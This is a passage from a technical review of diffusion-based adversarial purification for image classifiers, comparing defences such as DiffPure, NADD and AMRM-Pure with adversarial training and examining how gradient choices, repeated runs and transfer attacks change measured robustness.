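DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image, leaving its broad layout visible, and a diffusion model then removes the noise and redraws the fine detail. Unlike Defense-GAN, DiffPure doesn't replace the image with the closest one in a generator's range, so it needs no search or restarts. Its output varies from run to run because both the added noise and the denoising are random.

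Nie and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images never increases as noise is added to both. They concluded that enough noise "washes out" the perturbation.

A calculation for a single CIFAR-10 image suggests that the usual amount of noise falls well short of that. On a common schedule with 1,000 levels, ᾱ, which sets how much of the image remains after noise is added, is about 0.90 at level 100. Relative to the image, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43 on the 0–255 scale, five times the attacker's limit of 8. But the attacker can change all 3,072 pixel values in a coordinated pattern, while the noise is independent in each value and largely cancels out. Measured along that pattern, the perturbation is √3,072 × 8/43, or about ten standard deviations, so anyone who knew the pattern could still detect it almost every time.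 The defence therefore depends on the denoiser being unaffected by the remaining perturbation, but the denoiser is a neural network that an attacker can also target.

Adding more noise eventually erases the class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate this with two classes of data, clustered around +1 and −1. Suppose the denoiser returns every noisy value to the cluster on its side of zero. As the noise increases, the chance that a point starting at +1 ends up in the wrong class rises from 0.1% when ᾱ is 0.9 to 16% when it is 0.5 and 37% when it is 0.1. When more noise was added to a photograph of a panda, the model first lost details such as a bamboo stick, and then the animal became unrecognisable.

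Nie and colleagues also bounded the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where a is the attacker's perturbation, γ grows with the noise level, C_δ depends mainly on the number of pixel values, and C_s limits how strongly the model can push an image. The perturbation appears at full size however much noise the defender adds, so the bound is lowest with no purification at all. It captures the cost of noise and none of the benefit. In the CIFAR-10 example, with δ = 1%, the middle term is already about eight times the size of the largest possible perturbation.

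The right amount of noise therefore has to be found by experiment. Lee and Kim (2023) varied it from 30 to 300 levels on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. As the noise increased, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose until about level 200 and then dropped.

### Why the first results were too high

A proper attack on DiffPure needs gradients through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate images takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation and recovers the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. This avoids storing the intermediate images, but the gradient is exact only if the numerical solver makes no errors, and a real denoiser's finite steps introduce them.

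With these gradients, DiffPure seemed to beat adversarial training under AutoAttack by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.68 on ImageNet.

Lee and Kim used a cruder shortcut that worked much better. They built a copy of the purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps, and differentiated through the copy directly. They then tested the resulting images against the full purifier. Each attack in the table had an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on CIFAR-10.

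| Attack on DiffPure | Source of gradients | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | Treats the purifier as if it changed nothing | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened copy | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT | Shortened copy | 46.84% |

DiffPure lost 27.5 points when only the source of the gradients changed. AutoAttack was a much easier test than PGD here, although it is usually harder. The PGD attack used EOT with 20 random runs per gradient, which suits a randomised defence.

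GDMP, a purifier that steers the denoised picture towards the incoming one, did even worse. Its accuracy was 75.59% under BPDA but 24.06% when the attack used gradients from a shortened copy of the purifier. Turning the steering off raised accuracy under the second attack to 38.44%, and steering by the similarity measure SSIM lowered it to 6.88%. Steering helped on clean images, where SSIM gave the best accuracy of the three, at 93.75%. Under attack, the incoming picture contains the perturbation, so steering towards it restores what the purifier should remove.

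*DiffAttack* (2023) identified three obstacles to attacking these purifiers: vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. The attack saves memory by processing the denoising chain in segments, and adds a loss based on the intermediate images. It is unrelated to the image-editing attack of the same name. The paper reported 46.88% accuracy under this attack for a DiffPure-style defence on CIFAR-10, almost exactly what Lee and Kim had found.

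### Exact gradients and repeated runs

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, May 2026) removed the need for approximate gradients. Its attack saves the picture and the random noise at every denoising step in ordinary computer memory. It then computes the gradient backwards, recalculating one step at a time on the graphics processor and multiplying the results by the chain rule. This keeps the processor's memory use constant however many steps there are, but roughly doubles the time. The gradients matched those of the standard method to within about one part in a million.

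Du and colleagues also addressed a problem with how attacks are scored. Suppose a defence classifies an image correctly in 95% of runs, and a 100-step attack tests the image once after each step, stopping at the first mistake. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so the attack will almost certainly be counted as a success even though the defence nearly always gets the image right. When Du and colleagues took the final images from *DiffAttack*'s code and averaged the classifier's output over 50 fresh runs, accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the published 46.88%.

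Scoring each finished image on one run causes a different error, because the result depends on chance. In three repeats of an attack on the same 60 images, single-run accuracy ranged from 48% to 58%, while the 50-run average ranged only from 55% to 58%.

Averaging also changes the defence being tested. If one run is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 50 runs is right about 90% of the time, and an image that most runs misclassify will almost certainly be misclassified by the vote. For the DiffPure-style defence, averaging raised clean accuracy from 89% to 93% and lowered accuracy under attack from 45.69% to 42.75%. A defender who runs the purifier once per image, as DiffPure does, gets the 89% and 45.69% figures.

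The table gives accuracy under attack with exact gradients, averaged over 50 runs, next to earlier results for similar defences.

| Defence | Earlier result | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure type, CIFAR-10 | 70.64% (adjoint) | 41.76% |
| DiffPure type, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40.93% (adjoint) | 22% |
| DiffPure type, ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% (adjoint) | 34% |
| Energy-based model, CIFAR-10 | 54.90% (BPDA) | 6.08% |

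An energy-based model scores how plausible an image is. This defence uses one to clean an image in 1,500 small, noisy steps towards more plausible images. The first attack to use full gradients removed almost all of its robustness.

On CIFAR-10, exact gradients improved on Lee and Kim's shortcut by only about five points. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where Lee and Kim measured 38.71% for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 and Du and colleagues measured 22%. However, Du and colleagues tested only 100 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about eight points either way, and they ran 50 attack steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 20.

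The diffusion model also has to be trained on pictures similar to those it cleans. When Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food, accuracy under attack was 7.65%, compared with 35.48% for the same type of model trained on CIFAR-10. Training on a dataset that combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures gave 37.89%.

### New purifiers in 2026

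Several newer purifiers do better than DiffPure. Lee and Kim's own design purifies the image eight times, adding little noise in the early rounds and more in the last two. Other groups fine-tuned the diffusion model for purification or steered it with the classifier's confidence.

NADD, from January 2026, starts with far more noise than DiffPure and uses the incoming image to guide the denoising. Each step mixes the model's own denoising step with a pull towards x + u, where x is the incoming image and u is a random vector of limited length. The pull weakens as the noise falls and stops before the end. Nguyen and colleagues hoped u would keep the result close to the original without reproducing the perturbation. But the longest u that helped, about 1, changes each value in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.02, which hides little of the perturbation. Stopping the pull early seems to matter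 more, since accuracy under attack was close to zero when the pull continued to the end, the same problem GDMP had.

*AMRM-Pure* takes a different approach. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, start from models that learn by hiding patches of an image and filling them in from the visible ones. On a clean photograph of a roll of tape, such a model rebuilt a hidden hole mainly from a similar hole nearby. After an attack too faint to see, it relied on distant patches that looked nothing like it, and the reconstruction suffered. The defence therefore adjusts the image to make reconstruction easier:

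x ← clip(x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(x)))

L_rec is the reconstruction error, λ is the step size and "clip" limits the total change. This is essentially PGD used for defence. The best version uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model trained on partly hidden images, and fine-tunes it with the classification loss. Fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 50.57% to 62.13%.

The next table compares these purifiers with adversarial training. All the defences use a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, and the attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 8. For the purifiers, PGD ran for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs.

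| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, tested by Lee and Kim | 90.07% | 46.84% | 63.60% | 81.45% |
| Lee and Kim's eight rounds | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.47% | 88.40% |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% | 71.09% | 85.24% |
| *AMRM-Pure*, fine-tuned | 93.11% | 62.13% | 75.83% | – |
| Adversarial training with generated images (2021) | 87.51% | 66.01% | 63.38% | – |
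| Adversarial training with generated images (2023) | 91.12% | – | 63.35% | – |

The purifiers are more accurate than adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack but less accurate under PGD. Dou and colleagues report that *AMRM-Pure* beats adversarial training by more than 12 points, but they compare the two using only AutoAttack, which they note overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on a defence's true robust accuracy, so the fairer figure for each defence is its lowest. By that measure, the adversarially trained networks reach about 63% and the best purifier 62%. With a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, NADD reaches 60.01% and the best adversarially trained model in the same comparison reaches 66.56%.

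Even the 62% may be too high. Dou and colleagues attacked *AMRM-Pure* with exact gradients, but its purification step uses the sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. If the attack differentiated that step as written, it treated the purifier's correction as a constant, even though the correction depends on the image. Its gradient would then be the same as BPDA's, apart from the clipping. Attacks have already broken earlier defences that relied on shattered gradients of this kind.

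The last column shows that BPDA can reveal little about a defence's robustness. Nguyen and colleagues present NADD's 85.24% accuracy as evidence of resilience, but BPDA does not differentiate through the purifier. Du and colleagues ran the same type of attack on the DiffPure-style defence and measured 86.08% accuracy, compared with 41.76% under an attack using exact gradients. NADD's 59.52% is much better evidence because that attack used gradients through the purifier. Nguyen and colleagues still recommend further tests by attackers who tailor their images to NADD's noise and corrections.

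### Is purification ahead on ImageNet?

The NADD paper reports 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ budget of 4, which it claims is a record for both purification and adversarial training. It compares this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020, which scored 39.11%.

There are three reasons to doubt the record. The results are labelled AutoAttack, but the figures listed for DiffPure and for Lee and Kim's method are identical to those Lee and Kim got with PGD and EOT, so it's unclear which attack was used on NADD. DiffPure's own score on this test roughly halved when Du and colleagues used exact gradients and more steps. The adversarially trained models in the comparison are also old. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, July 2026) ran PGD with the same budget on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. It fooled a ResNet-50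 from 2020 on 32.2% of the images and a newer ConvNeXt-B on 14.2%.

The case for purification is stronger when the attack differs from the one used in adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported gains of up to 36 points against unfamiliar attacks, but they measured these before anyone had exposed the weakness of adjoint gradients. Against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.5, NADD's lowest score was 81.03%, while the best adversarially trained network of the same size scored 78.80%. The purifier needed no retraining for the new norm.

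Purification takes time for every image. On a current graphics processor, cleaning one ImageNet picture takes about 4 seconds with DiffPure, 47 with Lee and Kim's eight rounds, and 1 with NADD.

Combining purification with adversarial training doesn't help either. Lee and Kim placed a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier that had 69.03% accuracy under attack on its own. With 100 levels of noise, accuracy fell to 58.24%, and with 200 it fell to 52.97%. The same combination had looked like an improvement when evaluated with the adjoint method.

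### One attack for many purifiers

All these tests assume that the attacker has the purifier. Wang and colleagues tested whether keeping the purifier secret would be safer. They used 500 ImageNet-style pictures and put an ordinary ResNet-50 behind every purifier. They ran 40 steps of PGD through a simple diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then gave the resulting images to eight other purifiers that the attacker had never seen or queried.

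The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier. In the "PGD, no purifier" column, the attacker ignored purification. The other attacks used the simple purifier as a stand-in. DiffBreak, first published in 2024, limits the perceptual distance LPIPS instead of the ℓ∞ norm.

| Purifier in use | PGD, no purifier | BPDA with EOT | Wang and colleagues' attack | DiffBreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
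| None | 100.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% | 49.6% |
| Noise and blur | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% | 69.4% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% | 53.0% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% | 47.6% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% | 63.4% |

ContrastDiff and SSNI are diffusion purifiers from 2024 and 2025. SSNI adjusts the noise for each image, but it was the easiest diffusion purifier to fool. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 79.5% of the time across all eight purifiers. Their paper reports an average of 80.4% because it includes the undefended classifier. Some errors would have happened without the attack, since the purifiers caused mistakes on 2% to 13% of clean images.

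Hiding the purifier therefore gives little protection to a defender whose classifier is public. The experiment doesn't cover a defender who hides both, because the attacker always had the exact classifier used with the purifiers. The attacker's choice of stand-in for the purifier also matters, since images made through a simple blur fooled DiffPure less than 8% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also measured how purifiers handle small changes to an image. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value, repeated this five times, and compared the purifier's average output with its output for the original image. A purifier that undid the changes would return nearly the same values each time. Instead, at many locations the output moved in the same direction whether the input had gone up or down. They conclude that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations and rarely reverse them. At the remaining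 sensitive locations, the output still depended on the perturbation. These locations overlapped between purifiers, which would explain why one attack worked on so many purifiers.

The same study explains why BPDA failed. Blurring and compression leave a picture nearly unchanged, so ignoring them when computing gradients does little harm. Diffusion purifiers, however, make substantial, structured changes even to clean images, so ignoring them makes the gradients inaccurate.

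### What a certificate adds

A certificate is a proof, so it avoids disputes about gradients. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, obtained one by combining a diffusion model with randomized smoothing. For each image x, the method

1. makes thousands of copies of x and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each;
2. removes the noise from each copy with a single step of the diffusion model;
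3. classifies the copies and returns the most common label.

If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, no change to x with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. The guarantee works because moving x slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, and two clouds that overlap heavily can't produce very different votes. With σ = 0.25, a 90% share gives a radius of 0.32 and a 99% share gives 0.58. Since the method estimates p from a finite number of copies, the certificate comes with a small, stated chance of being wrong.

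The argument holds however the denoiser and the classifier work. A better diffusion model raises p, and therefore the radius, and the classifier doesn't need to be retrained. Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5.

That radius is small. It allows each of the 150,528 values in a standard ImageNet input to change by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, if the change is spread evenly. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by 4 steps has an ℓ2 size of 6.1, twelve times that radius.

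DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise, so a majority vote over many of its runs would give the same kind of certificate. At level 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1, and a 99% share of the votes would give a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.39. The ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 can reach an ℓ2 size of 1.74, so they can break DiffPure without contradicting the guarantee.

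This certificate, like the ones Song and colleagues bypassed, doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If 99% of the noisy copies of a generated 3 are classified as an 8, the method certifies the answer 8.

### Attacks without a pixel limit

DiffBreak gives some idea of how well purifiers work against attacks with no pixel limit. Wang and colleagues held its images to an LPIPS distance of 0.0258 from the originals, about a fifth of the distance for the diffusion attack IDATA, so the changes were subtle for an unrestricted attack. The images fooled the classifier 53.0% of the time with DiffPure and 49.6% of the time with no purifier, so DiffPure did not reduce the errors.

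On their project page, Nie and colleagues state that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. DiffPure is designed to preserve an image's broad structure, which includes any change of colour across a whole region. Recolouring attacks, such as the three that *SCOOTER* showed to its participants, rely on such changes.

Whether purification works on pictures that an attacker generates from scratch should depend on what causes the classifier's mistake. Plain classifier guidance adds little more than a small perturbation, which DiffPure may well remove if the attacker hasn't planned for purification. NatADiff adds visible features of the wrong class, such as something banana-like in a picture of a burger. These features are typical of what a diffusion model generates and large enough to survive moderate noise, and noise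 strong enough to erase them could also erase the burger.

An attacker can also prepare for purification by averaging the classifier's loss over many purified versions of a generated 3, as EOT does. This favours pictures that are still misclassified after purification. DiffPure would then return a slightly different 3, and the classifier would still classify it as an 8.
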